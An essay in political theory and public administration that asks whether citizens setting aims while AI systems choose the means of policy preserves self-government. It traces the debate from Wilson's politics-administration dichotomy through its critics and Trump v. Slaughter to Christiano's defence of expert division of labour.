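# Citizens choosing aims while AI chooses means as a democratic division of labor

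## What it means for citizens to choose aims and AI to choose means

Some theorists of democracy hold that a people can govern itself without deciding everything. Citizens decide what government should achieve, by voting on it or through the representatives they elect, and experts work out how to achieve it. Extending this division of labor to artificial intelligence would leave the citizens' role unchanged and give much of the experts' work to AI systems. The result would be AI administration, the use of AI systems to choose or carry out the means of public policy. For example, voters might tell their government to reduce economic inequality, and an AI system would then find the tax rates that do it. Part of the appeal is that aims are easier to discuss than means. Citing the political scientist Sven Steinmo, Mökander and Schroeder (2024) observe in *Artificial intelligence, rationalization,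 and the limits of control in the public sector* that few people understand the details of tax policy, but anyone can join an argument about what taxes are for.

### Aims, means and constraints

An aim is an outcome or priority that citizens, directly or through elected representatives, tell government to pursue. A means is a rule, instrument or action that someone chooses to achieve that aim. For example, shortening hospital waits is an aim, and hiring nurses is a means. A constraint is a limit that the means must respect even when breaking it would serve the aim better. For instance, a constitution may forbid police from searching homes at random, even if doing so would solve more burglaries.

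The same thing can be an aim or a means. When a finance minister cuts taxes to increase growth, the cut is a means and growth is the aim. But most people who want growth want it because it makes lives better, which makes growth a means to welfare. Anyone who says that citizens should choose the aims therefore has to say how general those aims should be. If citizens choose only the most general aim, such as "make people better off", whoever picks the means decides nearly all of what we ordinarily call politics. If citizens choose specifics, down to the tax and its rate, the experts have little left to do.

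Delegation means giving someone else the power to decide, as when a legislature tells an agency to set pollution limits. Discretion is the freedom to choose among the options that the instructions leave open. The vaguer the instructions, the more discretion the agency has.

Legitimacy is a government's moral standing to make decisions that bind its citizens. Discussions of AI often confuse it with fairness. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024), a paper on automated decision systems, treats legitimacy as a matter of whether a system should have power over people at all, and fairness as a matter of how it should exercise that power. A benefits algorithm could make errors at the same rate for every group and still lack legitimacy if nobody entitled to do so had given it the power to decide.

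### The chain of delegation

Voters almost never instruct an official directly. Strøm (2000), in *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies*, describes parliamentary democracy as a set of delegation relationships, each open to agency problems, meaning that the person given power may want something different from whoever gave it and may be hard to monitor. A later book with the same title, by Strøm, Müller and Bergman (2003), follows delegation through four stages in 17 West European countries: from voters to members of parliament, from parliament to the prime minister and cabinet, within the cabinet, and from ministers to civil servants. Strøm thinks parliamentary systems may be well suited to avoiding the choice of the wrong person for a job, but he is less confident that they can stop people in office from acting against the wishes of those who chose them.

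Legislatures accept these risks because they need expert knowledge. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) begins its history in 1887, when Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission to regulate railroads. Judges and legislators could not set rates quickly or expertly enough, so a commission of experts did it for them. According to Caputo, this created a dilemma that has lasted ever since, the "capability-accountability trap". Government must become more sophisticated to solve new technical problems, but this makes it harder for courts, Congress and the public to follow what it does.

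AI lengthens the chain of delegation when an official hands part of a task to an AI system, often one built by a private vendor. Lawyers call this passing-on of already delegated power subdelegation. Contractors took part in developing 72% of the US federal AI uses that are in full operation and have developers on record, according to the Brookings Institution study *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026).

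It is hard to tell where an official's decision ends and an AI system's begins. Scott Kupor, who directs the federal government's personnel office, addresses this problem in his guidance to agencies, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026). According to Kupor, a signature is not enough to show that the official made the decision. The official has made it if they read the applicant's file and reached an independent conclusion. But if officials merely ratify the software's recommendation, its output is a principal basis of the decision, even if the form records a human review.

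### From an aim to an action

If a city tells an AI system to make ambulances faster, the city has set an aim, but many choices remain before an ambulance leaves its depot.

Someone has to pick a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the city wants. An obvious candidate is the time from an emergency call to the crew's arrival. The city could track the average time, the slowest times, or the share of crews that arrive within some limit, and a plan that improves one of these can worsen another. People often settle for whatever data they already have. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness in machine learning, give the example of crime prediction. Nobody can record every crime, so developers train systems on arrests, even though many crimes lead to no arrest and the police choose whom to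 arrest.

The proxy goes into an objective function, the formula whose value the system tries to maximize or minimize. If the formula has several components, it also needs weights, numbers that set how much each component counts relative to the others. The city presumably cares about cost as well as speed, and more about a stopped heart than a sprained ankle. The system also needs constraints, for example that no crew works beyond its legal hours and no district goes without cover.

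Writing down aims and their limits matters more for software than for a person. An experienced dispatch manager asked for faster service will probably assume that nobody wants the outlying villages abandoned. In reinforcement learning, software tries actions and repeats the ones that raise its score. Mökander and Schroeder point out that a system trained this way gives no weight to anything missing from its objective function and constraints.

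The computing then starts with prediction, which estimates what the city does not know, such as where tonight's calls will come from or how likely it is that a caller with chest pain is having a heart attack. Search compares possible plans, perhaps many thousands of ways to station the same vehicles, and keeps the one that scores best. Many systems also need a threshold, the score or probability above which they act, such as how likely a heart attack must be before a crew sets out with its siren on. A low threshold will send crews racing to cases of indigestion, while a high one will leave some patients in real danger waiting. Finally, the system acts, perhaps by showing a suggestion on a dispatcher's screen or by sending an order straight to the crew.

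Some of these steps need only facts and computing power. Others need a value judgment, meaning a judgment about what matters, or how much, that facts alone do not settle. Choosing the weights is the clearest example.

### Written rules, training data and plain instructions

Who makes these choices, and whether anyone can see them afterwards, depends on how the system works.

In the oldest kind of system, people write the rules and the software applies them. Gerrits, in *Soul of a new machine*, gives the example of a speed camera, which registers an offence when a driver exceeds the limit. Much software for deciding who qualifies for benefits works the same way. This is mostly the safest case for democratic control, but Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan note that a programmer who has to turn a vague rule into code may resolve the vagueness alone, and so end up making policy. Rules fixed in advance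 also fail in cases that nobody foresaw. They describe a system for deciding who should receive a state-funded caregiver, which had a field for foot problems, where an assessor entered that an amputee had none.

A trained system gets its rules from data. It may imitate past human judgments, as essay-grading software imitates teachers' marks, or it may predict an outcome that people have chosen as a target. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan give the example of college admissions. A college that wants academically successful students uses grade average as a proxy for success, trains a model on the records of past students, and admits the applicants with the highest predicted grades. Here people choose the target and have some say over the criteria, while a statistical fit to the records determines how much each criterion counts.

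Those learned weights differ from the weights in the city's objective function. A learned weight measures how well something predicts grades, not how much grades ought to matter compared with hardship or character. According to the paper, this method shifts debate from how each criterion should affect the decision to which target to choose, and makes a principle such as need harder to include. The stakes can be high even when the system only advises. Gerrits describes software that predicts how livestock disease will spread and may recommend quarantining one farm or a whole region, or destroying every animal in the infected area. The software's power depends on whether officials follow its recommendations.

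General-purpose AI agents take instructions in ordinary language and can carry out tasks with many steps, such as searching records, running code and sending out the results. The city could type what it wants for ambulances without anyone writing an objective function. The agent would then choose the proxy, the weights and the threshold based on how it interprets that request. Unless the city demands a written plan, the council may have no formula to inspect or amend.

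### Automating a rule and optimizing it

Mökander and Schroeder distinguish two ways governments can use AI. One is to automate a policy that people have already set, for example by having software calculate what each taxpayer owes under rates that parliament has passed. People then wait to see what results the policy produces. The other is to optimize, which means that people define the result they want and the system revises the policy to try to achieve it.

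Mökander and Schroeder imagine a country whose politicians broadly agree on reducing economic inequality, though they admit such agreement is unlikely. Policymakers write a goal function using measures such as the Gini index, a standard measure of income inequality. They decide which policy settings the system may change, including the tax base, rates and exemptions, and which data it may use. The system then tries out tax policies on the population, observes how people respond, and keeps adjusting. It would need a constraint to stop it from eliminating inequality entirely. Mökander and Schroeder suggest the philosopher John Rawls's maximin principle, which seeks the greatest welfare for the worst-off.

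No state sets taxes this way, but researchers have tested parts of the idea in simulation. Mökander and Schroeder cite the AI Economist, a system that found tax policies yielding higher social welfare than standard baselines did.

Automation takes discretion away from the front-line official who used to handle the case, and some political philosophers welcome this because it leaves citizens less dependent on an official's whim. Optimization creates new discretion and gives it to the system. The full division of labor requires optimization because citizens would choose only the aim. For example, they might choose lower inequality, and the system would then set tax rates without a vote by citizens or their representatives.

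### How far governments have gone

The United States publishes a yearly inventory of AI uses in its federal agencies. The White House Office of Management and Budget released the latest government-wide edition, covering 2025, in April 2026. According to Caputo, who cites the inventory, it lists 3,611 uses, and agencies classed 445 of them as high-impact. A use is high-impact when an AI output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or other significant effects on, for instance, civil rights, safety, or access to housing and jobs.

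The growth rate of federal AI uses depends on which 2024 count is the starting point. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) gives an increase of 105% over 2024, and Brookings gives 69%. FedScoop, a news site on government technology, reported that the 2024 list first held about 1,700 uses and later grew to 2,133. The lower growth rate fits the larger count. Some of the growth also comes from changes in what agencies report. NASA went from 18 uses to 425 largely because it began to list research projects, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

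The total is imprecise in other ways. It includes plans, pilots and retired systems but leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Global Government Forum puts the number deployed or piloted at 1,818. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) allowed agencies to certify some uses of off-the-shelf commercial products without listing each one, so the count probably understates the spread of general-purpose tools. An OMB official told a conference that more than three quarters of the major agencies had reported giving a leading chatbot to at least 10,000 employees.

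Many of the listed uses are back-office work, and counting them doesn't measure how much discretion each system has. Agencies decide for themselves which uses to label high-impact, and they left the label off 110 uses in categories that OMB presumes to be high-impact, so the high-impact figure is less informative than it should be. Valerie Wirtschafter, the Brookings researcher who analyzed the inventory, called the "principal basis" test "extremely narrow" in an interview with FedScoop. Brookings also found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards.

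The Administration for Children and Families, a federal welfare agency, comes close to this division of labor on a small scale. An elected president set the aim in executive orders against diversity programs, and the agency has software tools that look for grants and job descriptions in conflict with them.

Since then, the pressure has been to do more of this. In an August 2026 memorandum, Kupor warned agencies that failing to use AI might be harming the quality of their hiring. In October, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reported a speech by Rudolf Rojas, an IT security lead at the Agriculture Department. He said that his department no longer had the staff to keep a person involved in every AI task, and that the tools would have to do the work and report back, with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring. An adviser at Customs and Border Protection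 who spoke at the same event wanted to keep people involved. Caputo sees a wider pattern of the government cutting its human experts just as it adopts AI.

### Two questions

Citizens who set the goals and could check the results would have real control over what their government achieves, but much less over what it does to them in the process. Whether that loss matters, and so whether choosing the aims amounts to self-government, depends on what self-government is for.

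Choosing the means can involve choosing policy. If a city asks only for faster ambulances, someone must first decide which patients should be reached faster and how much longer the others can wait.

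## Wilson's separation of politics from administration and its postwar critics

In *The Study of Administration* (1887), Woodrow Wilson, later president of the United States, argued that officials could choose means without taking over the work of politicians. Politicians would set the tasks, and trained officials would work out how to perform them. Scholars later called this doctrine the politics-administration dichotomy. In its simplest form, it treats deciding policy and carrying it out as separate functions, performed by different people.

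### The spoils system and Wilson's remedy

Wilson was writing against the spoils system, under which the party that won an election gave government jobs to its supporters. Sager and Rosser, in *The politics of the politics-administration dichotomy*, describe corruption as rampant at the time, because officials usually got their posts through ties to politicians and captains of industry. In 1881 Charles Guiteau, who had wanted a diplomatic post in France, shot President James Garfield, who died weeks later. Congress responded with the Pendleton Act of 1883, which set up the first merit-based US civil service, according to Harding University's lecture notes *Woodrow Wilson*.

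Wilson saw honest appointments as only a start. Government was taking on harder work, such as supervising the railroads, and Americans had spent a century arguing about constitutions while neglecting how to run an office. He wanted a permanent staff who had passed technical examinations and had wide discretion. The public would act as an "authoritative critic" of the results. He thought Americans tried to do too much by vote, and he compared self-government to housekeeping, where the head of a household need not cook dinner and the cook needs a free hand with the fires and ovens.

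Wilson also thought that discretion made officials easier to hold responsible. The public knows whom to praise or blame when one person has the power to do a job, but officials who share that power can each escape blame.

Wilson's plan required Americans to learn from Prussia and France, where absolute rulers had built the most efficient bureaucracies. He argued that a method can be separated from its purpose, just as someone who sees a murderer sharpening a knife cleverly can copy the sharpening without copying the murder. A sharp edge is as useful to a cook as to a killer, but the methods of a government office are harder to separate from their purpose. An office that works fast because nobody may object to its decisions suits a despot better than a democracy. Wilson himself described Napoleon's reforms as indifferent to popular choice and thought that only a despot could have imposed them.

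Wilson was less clear about where politics stops. He assigned great and universal matters to politics and small, individual ones to administration, but elsewhere he called every application of a general law to a particular case an act of administration, giving the easy examples of delivering the mail and hanging a criminal. He also distinguished between "general plans and special means", and added that an official should have a will of his own in choosing the means. He admitted that any line between the two functions would wander "up hill and down dale".

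A railroad commissioner who decides whether a freight rate for wheat is reasonable applies a general law to a particular case, which looks like administration. But the decision may also settle whether farmers far from the market can stay in business. Stillman (1973), in *Woodrow Wilson and the Study of Administration*, concluded that Wilson had raised more issues than he resolved because he never defined the field's boundaries.

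### Goodnow's two functions and Weber's official

Frank Goodnow, a scholar of administrative law, tried to draw a boundary in *Politics and Administration* (1900). He defined politics as expressing the state's will and administration as executing it. Wilson had avoided this formula because he thought officials had wills of their own. Sager and Rosser trace the formula to the German philosopher Hegel, who saw the legislature and the executive as organs of one body, in which the legislature wills and the executive acts.

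Goodnow did not assign each function to a single branch of government. An official who writes a regulation, for example, is helping to express the state's will. He also thought that politicians needed some control over execution, because a law has no effect if officials ignore it, and that political parties supplied much of this control in the United States. He wanted to shield only fact-gathering, the judging of individual cases, and the running of technical services from politics, so his position was milder than the word "dichotomy" suggests.

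According to Sager and Rosser, Wilson and Goodnow wanted to protect administration from politicians, whereas the German sociologist Max Weber wanted to protect politics from administrators. Germany came out of the First World War with weak politicians and a powerful bureaucracy, and Weber feared that the officials would end up ruling. In his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, he said that an official who thinks an order is wrong should object. If the superior insists, the official should carry it out as conscientiously as if he agreed with it. A politician, by contrast, must fight for a position and take personal responsibility for it.

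Weber's official is useful to a democracy because voters can change what the bureaucracy does without replacing the people in it. The danger is that such an official will also work loyally for a bad government. A vague aim also leaves the official with many choices that no order covers, so the official can't make them simply by obeying.

### Three claims inside one doctrine

People who argue about the dichotomy are often arguing about different claims. One is a rule that officials should stay out of party politics. Another is a factual claim that officials do not make policy. The third is a conceptual claim that policy can be distinguished from execution, even if the same person does both.

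An administrator can follow the rule of conduct even when the description is false. A tax inspector who has never campaigned for anyone may decide that her office will investigate restaurants this year and leave landlords alone. She has followed the rule, but she has also made policy. Anyone who calls the description false for this reason has to distinguish setting a priority from following one.

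Sager and Rosser similarly divide the dichotomy into normative, empirical and analytical versions. They reject the first two and keep the third as a research tool. But their normative version requires politics and administration to be functionally separate, which demands more than staying out of party politics. One objection they report is that policy would be better if experts helped to make it. This objection supports letting the tax inspector advise on tax law, but not letting her campaign for a party.

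### What the critics attacked

By the 1950s many scholars treated the dichotomy as obsolete. Overeem (2010), in *The politics-administration dichotomy*, attributes much of this decline to a change of vocabulary. In 1933 Luther Gulick, an American expert on public administration, argued that any government employee with discretion has to determine policy. After that, writers increasingly contrasted administration with "policy" rather than with "politics", as Wilson had. A doctrine about keeping officials away from party bosses now seemed to forbid them from determining policy, which they did every day. Gulick still wanted politicians to leave administrative details alone, but only because specialization seemed to give better results.

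If officials make policy, someone has to make sure they do it responsibly. Carl Friedrich, a political scientist at Harvard, argued in 1940 that making policy and executing it form one continuous process. He thought legislators could not properly check technical decisions they did not understand, so a responsible official had to satisfy other professionals, who could judge the work, and also respond to public feeling. Herman Finer, a British political scientist, replied in 1941 that an official's sense of duty was no substitute for a superior who could punish. He wanted elected representatives to direct officials in as much detail as was technically feasible.

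Friedrich rejected the separation as a description of government, and he also doubted that anyone could separate policy from execution even in thought. Finer's position didn't depend on the separation in either sense, because he could accept that officials had discretion and still insist that they answer to elected superiors for how they used it. Much of the disagreement is about who can recognize a bad technical decision. The politicians Finer relied on can't punish mistakes they don't detect, while the professionals Friedrich relied on may share a prejudice and approve one another's mistakes.

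Dwight Waldo, in *The Administrative State* (1948), attacked the belief that efficiency is a neutral standard that officials can pursue without taking sides. He pointed out that an action is efficient only for some purpose. A rifle, for example, is more efficient than a bag of meal for killing a bear but less efficient for keeping one alive. According to Overeem, Waldo found that earlier scholars had assumed true democracy and true efficiency were the same or could at least be reconciled.

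An official told to be efficient must also decide what to count as a cost. A passport office that closes its rural branches and spends less on each application has become more efficient only if nobody counts the hours applicants now spend traveling. Waldo's argument is therefore strongest against the idea that execution raises only technical questions. A person could accept that argument and still distinguish an instruction from the choices an official makes under it. Waldo did not want to give up the distinction entirely. Overeem quotes him as saying later that it "serves many useful purposes" in analyzing and running a government.

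Paul Appleby, a former senior federal official, denied in *Policy and Administration* (1949) that executives handle policy and administration separately. According to Overeem, Appleby thought the labels depend on a person's place in the hierarchy, because everyone calls decisions made at their own level and above "policy" and those they can leave to their subordinates "administration". A health minister may think of clinic opening hours as administration, while the receptionists think of them as policy. When people dispute the hours, the question moves up the hierarchy, and more officials come to see it as policy.

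Appleby's argument is a good one against describing politics and administration as separate, since officials at every level make what someone below them would call policy. The conceptual distinction survives it, although Overeem reads the argument as dissolving that too, because a question that is always both policy and administration does not really belong to either category. A woman can be a mother to one person and a daughter to another, and the two relationships are still different. Appleby shows that no list of topics will separate policy from administration, but an official at any level can still ask what the instructions settled and what they left open. Appleby also accepted the separation as a rule of conduct, since he wanted administrators to stay out of a dispute once it became a fight between parties.

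In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), Michael Lipsky studied workers at the bottom of the hierarchy who deal with the public directly, such as teachers, police officers and welfare workers. They have more cases than they have time for, and their rules are often too vague or too numerous to apply in full. So they develop routines for deciding whom to see first, whom to believe, and when to let someone off with a warning. Lipsky argued that these routines add up to the policy that citizens actually get.

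Overeem notes that critics in the 1930s and 1940s relied mostly on anecdotes and their own experience of government. He regards Lipsky's book as the most famous of the later studies that confirmed what they had said about discretion. The book is strong evidence against the separation as a description of how government works. It does little to weaken the conceptual distinction between politics and administration, because a researcher who reports that the police have stopped enforcing a law must compare what the law required with what the officers did.

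### Simon's factual and value premises

Herbert Simon accepted that administrators make decisions. In *Administrative Behavior*, written in the 1940s, he complained that Goodnow had come close to equating policy with deciding and administration with doing. He proposed dividing each decision into its premises instead.

Every decision needs both factual and value premises. A factual premise describes how the world is or what an action will cause, and observation can in principle show whether it is true. A value premise says what is good or what someone ought to do, which no observation can test. Because it depends partly on value premises, a decision as a whole can't be true or false, but a reviewer can take those premises as given and check whether the decision is the right one in light of the facts.

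Suppose a city is considering moving an ambulance station from its southern district to its northern one. The planners predict that average waits will fall by two minutes in the north and rise by three in the south. They can check these predictions against dispatch records, but to decide whether the city should make the move, someone has to judge how much a minute in the north matters compared with a minute in the south.

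In principle, elected representatives would supply the value premises and officials the factual ones. But Simon knew that legislatures lack the time to settle every value question, so officials have to settle some, and he wanted those officials to follow the community's values. He also thought that who should decide a question ought to depend on how much of it was factual, how much was a matter of value, and how disputed the facts were.

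Simon's proposal restores the old separation of politics from administration, but within each decision. This makes the separation much harder for Appleby to refute, because it no longer matters that the same person handles both factual and value premises. It also answers Waldo, since an official can calculate efficiency only after someone has said what counts as a benefit and what as a cost.

Dividing work by Simon's distinction between value and factual premises brings the problem back. No city council will vote on every value premise that an ambulance service needs, so whoever fills the gaps makes value judgments for the city. Factual premises also involve some value judgments, because how much evidence is enough depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that people often work out what they value only while comparing actual policies. If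 so, the council would have no complete set of value premises to hand over.

Simon's distinction is more useful for reviewing decisions than for assigning them. After the planners had made their proposal, the city council could require them to list their premises. The council could then check the predicted waiting times against the records and vote on the comparison between north and south. It would not need to have foreseen the question.

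### The dichotomy as a constitutional norm

Overeem defends the dichotomy by arguing that its founders, Wilson, Goodnow and Weber, were prescribing how officials and politicians should behave, not describing how they did. Evidence that people break a rule does not refute the rule, just as speeding does not show that there should be no speed limit.

He concedes that a norm is useless if people constantly violate it, but he thinks many officials and politicians still accept this one. In 1981 the political scientists Joel Aberbach, Robert Putnam and Bert Rockman saw signs that the two roles were merging in Western democracies. Aberbach and Rockman later acknowledged that officials who fully combine them are very rare. Steven Maynard-Moody and Marisa Kelly considered the dichotomy intellectually untenable, but when they analyzed 54 stories that public managers told about their dealings with elected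 officials, they found that the managers used it to guide their behavior.

Overeem applies the norm to party politics, which he distinguishes from the politics of policy. Officials may draft bills, advise ministers and interpret vague laws, but they should keep out of the contest between parties. He treats this as a constitutional principle closely related to the separation of powers. He also argues that discretion presupposes a distinction between policy and administration, because officials can have room to choose only within a framework that someone has set.

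Some critics suspect that the dichotomy survives because it is a useful myth. It lets officials present unpopular decisions as professional ones, and it lets politicians escape blame by leaving decisions to supposedly neutral agencies. Overeem replies that no one has supported this suspicion with systematic evidence. He adds that the myth could deceive people only if they already found the norm appealing. That is true, but citizens may still mistakenly believe that their officials are neutral, even if they are right to want neutrality.

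Overeem successfully defends the rule that officials should stay out of party politics, which the major critics had mostly not disputed and Appleby endorsed. But the rule doesn't give citizens control over policy, because an official with no party loyalty can still decide whose ambulance comes later. Citizens who want their own priorities to prevail need a way to find out about that decision and reverse it.

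### *Trump v. Slaughter* and insulated expertise

For 90 years, American constitutional law relied on something like the claim that expert officials do not make policy. The Federal Trade Commission polices unfair competition and consumer deception. Congress allowed the president to dismiss its five commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court upheld that limit. The justices called the commission a body of experts whose duties were "neither political nor executive", and said it enforced no policy except the policy of the law.

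In March 2025 President Trump fired the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of neglect or malfeasance. Slaughter sued, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against her in *Trump v. Slaughter* on June 29, 2026. Six justices held that the protection against removal violated the separation of powers, and they overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

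Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, noted that Congress told the commission to stop "unfair or deceptive" practices and left it to work out what those words cover. He regarded this power to fill in a law as executive power, which the Constitution gives to the president. He argued that the president must therefore be able to remove the people who use it, so that voters know whom to blame. He also doubted that shielding agencies from the president had ever produced rule by neutral experts, since it often just made them more subservient to Congress.

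This is close to Finer's reasoning that officials have real discretion and so must answer to someone the voters elected. But Finer wanted elected representatives to direct officials, and Congress had chosen to give these commissioners some independence. Justice Sonia Sotomayor stressed that choice in her dissent, which two other justices joined. She argued that Congress had built dozens of agencies on the understanding that it could protect their leaders, and that long fixed terms gave those leaders time to develop expertise. She also noted that the FTC's priorities had already shifted from one administration to the next. If so, elections could influence the commission even if the president could not fire its members at will.

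Justice Neil Gorsuch joined the majority and wrote a separate opinion tracing the independent agencies back to Wilson. He suggested that the hope of neutral expert government may have failed because policymaking, even by technical experts, almost always involves tradeoffs between competing values, a premise Waldo and Simon would have accepted.

Gorsuch's account of Wilson is less fair. He presents Wilson as wanting to keep the public away from the new bureaucracies, and quotes Wilson's comparison of public criticism to a rustic handling delicate machinery. But Wilson was referring to criticism of daily details, and in the next sentence he called public criticism of larger policy "altogether indispensable". He wanted a permanent staff to serve under statesmen who answered directly to public opinion, and he warned against dividing power among many hands. Five commissioners whom the president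 cannot freely dismiss fit that plan badly, even though Wilson, as president, signed the law creating the FTC. On who should lead an agency, *Slaughter* is closer to Wilson's 1887 essay than *Humphrey's Executor* was.

The ruling leaves some expertise insulated from the president. The U.S. Supreme Court did not decide whether Congress may protect the leaders of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, from being fired, and it noted that earlier national banks had also operated outside full presidential control. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) reports that, in a separate case that day, the justices ruled that the administration had failed to let a Federal Reserve governor argue her case when Trump fired her. Agencies can also still employ economists and engineers, but a commissioner who follows their advice against the president's wishes can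 now lose her job for it. Caputo thinks the Court has made it easier to see who is responsible for a decision but has made government less capable.

The permanent staff mattered more to Wilson's plan than the commissioners did. Civil-service law protects the staff, and *Slaughter* did not strike it down. That law exempts jobs of a "policy-making" character, among others, and Gorsuch noted that a 2026 rule applied the exemption to tens of thousands of additional positions. If Appleby and Lipsky were right, it is hard to say where such an exemption should stop, because even a food inspector makes policy when deciding which factories to visit first.

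## The democratic argument for leaving means to experts

If officials make policy whenever they fill a gap in their instructions, a self-governing people has to live with many decisions that no voter made. Thomas Christiano, a philosopher at the University of Arizona, thinks it can. In *The Rule of the Many* (1996) he argued that citizens are in control as long as they choose the aims and everyone else faithfully pursues them. He developed the argument in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) and in *Rational deliberation among experts and citizens* (2012). It has four premises:

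1. Each citizen should have an equal say over the direction of their society.
2. Finding good means takes knowledge that most citizens cannot acquire.
3. People who choose the means to aims that others have set do not set the society's direction.
4. Institutions can keep the people who choose the means competent and faithful to those aims.

If all four are true, citizens can rule while others choose the means.

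Christiano (2015) expects a lot of citizens when they choose aims. In *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State*, he says the aims have to be "reasonably determinate" and that citizens must also decide the trade-offs between them. Voters who ask for cheap energy and clean air, for example, must also decide how much more they would pay for a given improvement in air quality.

In the 2008 book, Christiano has legislators devise the means by passing laws. The 2012 essay adds a network of experts in universities, parties, interest groups and parts of the administration. These experts advise on policy and monitor its results, but politicians still legislate. Voters can remove a legislator at the next election, but not an economist in a ministry. Anyone who wants unelected officials to choose the means therefore has to show that citizens keep control when legislators delegate their power.

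### Why citizens should choose the aims

Christiano starts from the fact that people disagree about justice. Everyone's view of it is biased, partly because they know their own life better than other people's. People with less power over common decisions would therefore have good reason to think that others were discounting their interests. With an equal say, they can see that their society treats them as equals even when they lose a vote.

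The philosopher Richard Arneson has suggested that an autocrat who produced just outcomes would treat people as equals well enough. Christiano replies that people would still disagree about whether the outcomes were just, and those without a say would conclude that nobody was taking their interests into account. He rejects extra votes for the most competent on similar grounds, because any test of competence would be partisan.

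This is also Christiano's reason for not handing the aims to experts. He accepts that some people think better about moral questions than others, but there is no standard for identifying them that the whole public could accept. In *Public deliberation and the fact of expertise*, Holst and Molander defend a modest kind of moral expertise. In their view, someone who knows the arguments and has time to think them through will probably reach sound conclusions more often than someone who doesn't. But they admit that laypeople would struggle to tell which moral experts to trust, so Christiano's reason still holds.

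The philosopher Jason Brennan doubts that citizens are competent to choose aims either. In *Values-Only Voting?*, a post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians that draws on his book *Against Democracy*, he points out that many students in introductory courses can't grasp basic questions of political philosophy even when their grades depend on it. This is weak evidence, since a student can write a bad essay about justice and still know what matters to her.

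Brennan also argues that people need facts to choose between realistic aims, and this objection is harder to answer. A voter weighing cleaner rivers against economic growth needs to know roughly how much growth they would have to give up. Christiano makes the problem worse by asking citizens to settle the trade-offs. Experts could estimate what each option would sacrifice and leave the choice to voters, but voters would then be choosing among options that experts had defined.

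### What citizens don't know

Christiano thinks most citizens cannot master the economics, law and science behind legislation, because they have their own jobs to do. He reports in *Democracy, Participation, and Information* (2019) that between 30% and 60% of people get basic questions about politics wrong in surveys. In 1957, the economist Anthony Downs explained such ignorance by arguing that one vote hardly ever decides an election, so studying policy is rarely worth the effort.

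Christiano argues, against skeptics about democracy, that voters who know little about policy can still use political power to their own benefit. He compares them to drivers, most of whom can't explain how their car works but get where they are going because they rely on a mechanic. He also cites the economic historian Gavin Wright, who argues that the Voting Rights Act of 1965 did much to improve the fortunes of Black Americans in the South, and of poor whites whom literacy tests and poll taxes had burdened. Voters can apparently gain a lot from power without being able to design a policy. Christiano's case for leaving means to experts requires only that they can't design one, which few of his critics dispute.

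A bigger problem for him is that some citizens know much more than others. Downs noticed that people pick up political information at work without extra effort. A lawyer or a manager learns about regulation this way, while a dishwasher learns very little about it. Christiano cites research finding that American politicians respond more to the affluent. He also cites studies finding that this inequality is smaller in districts with strong unions, apparently in part because union members are better informed. If only well-off citizens can tell when experts are neglecting their aims, the experts have less reason to serve everyone else's aims.

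### More control, unequally shared

Christiano concedes that direct democracy, in which citizens vote on the laws themselves, seems to distribute control more equally than representation does. He still prefers representation because he thinks even the least powerful person would probably have more control when some people specialize. Without this division of labor, citizens would make decisions so badly that an equal share of control would be worth little. Christiano holds that an unequal distribution of a good is more just than an equal one if it gives everyone more of that good.

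Suppose the residents of a town vote on every pipe and valve in the water system. They have equal votes, but few of them understand plumbing, and the water stays brown. They then vote only on how clean the water should be and how much to pay for it, and they hire engineers to do the rest. The engineers now have more influence than anyone else, but the resident with the least influence has a better chance than before of getting the clean water she voted for.

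According to Christiano, she gains power in such a case, and power is different from well-being. A kind dictator could also have cleaned the water. She has gained power only if the engineers would have acted differently had the town voted differently.

The argument depends on what counts as control. A division of labor can give residents more control if control means getting the results they voted for, but if it means taking part in the decision, they gave some up when they hired the engineers. Christiano's comparison also shows at most that some division of labor is better than none. The least powerful resident might have even more control if the engineers had to ask each neighborhood which pipes to replace first.

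### Whether the choice of means leaves the direction alone

Brennan compares Christiano's citizens to a yacht owner who tells the captain where to go. Only the captain knows how to sail, but the owner is in charge and can fire the captain. The comparison makes Christiano's premise look obvious, at least if the people on board don't care how rough the crossing is. But a captain who also draws the charts and describes the ports has some influence over where the owner wants to go.

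Ivanković (2015) argues in *Christiano's Deliberative Expertism and Choice Architecture* that experts can have that kind of influence. He discusses framing effects, in which people choose differently when the same options are worded differently. In an example he takes from the philosopher Jamie Kelly, a legislator can propose either to raise taxes by 2% over last year or to maintain last year's rate of increase, which was also 2%. Kelly expects the second wording to win more support, because people tend to prefer whatever sounds like the status quo.

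Somebody has to word the question, so framing is unavoidable. Ivanković wants specialists to help remove misleading frames, while other experts and the public monitor them. This might work, but it gives the job to the people who best know how to abuse it. Ivanković cites an experiment by the political scientist James Druckman in which framing effects shrank when people who had seen competing frames discussed them in groups. Kelly reviewed the wider evidence on competing frames and found it inconclusive.

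Christiano found most of this persuasive. He agreed that inattentive voters who rely on shortcuts are easy to manipulate, said that adversarial public debate is partly meant to prevent this, and admitted that he had more work to do on the problem. His premise that people who choose the means leave the direction to citizens therefore holds only if those people don't also control how citizens see their options.

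Experts can also change the direction through value judgments in their technical work. Holst and Molander give the example of regulating a toxin. Somebody has to decide which harms count, whether it matters who suffers them, and how much environmental damage is acceptable for economic reasons. They think measuring the toxin's effects is fairly technical once someone has answered these questions.

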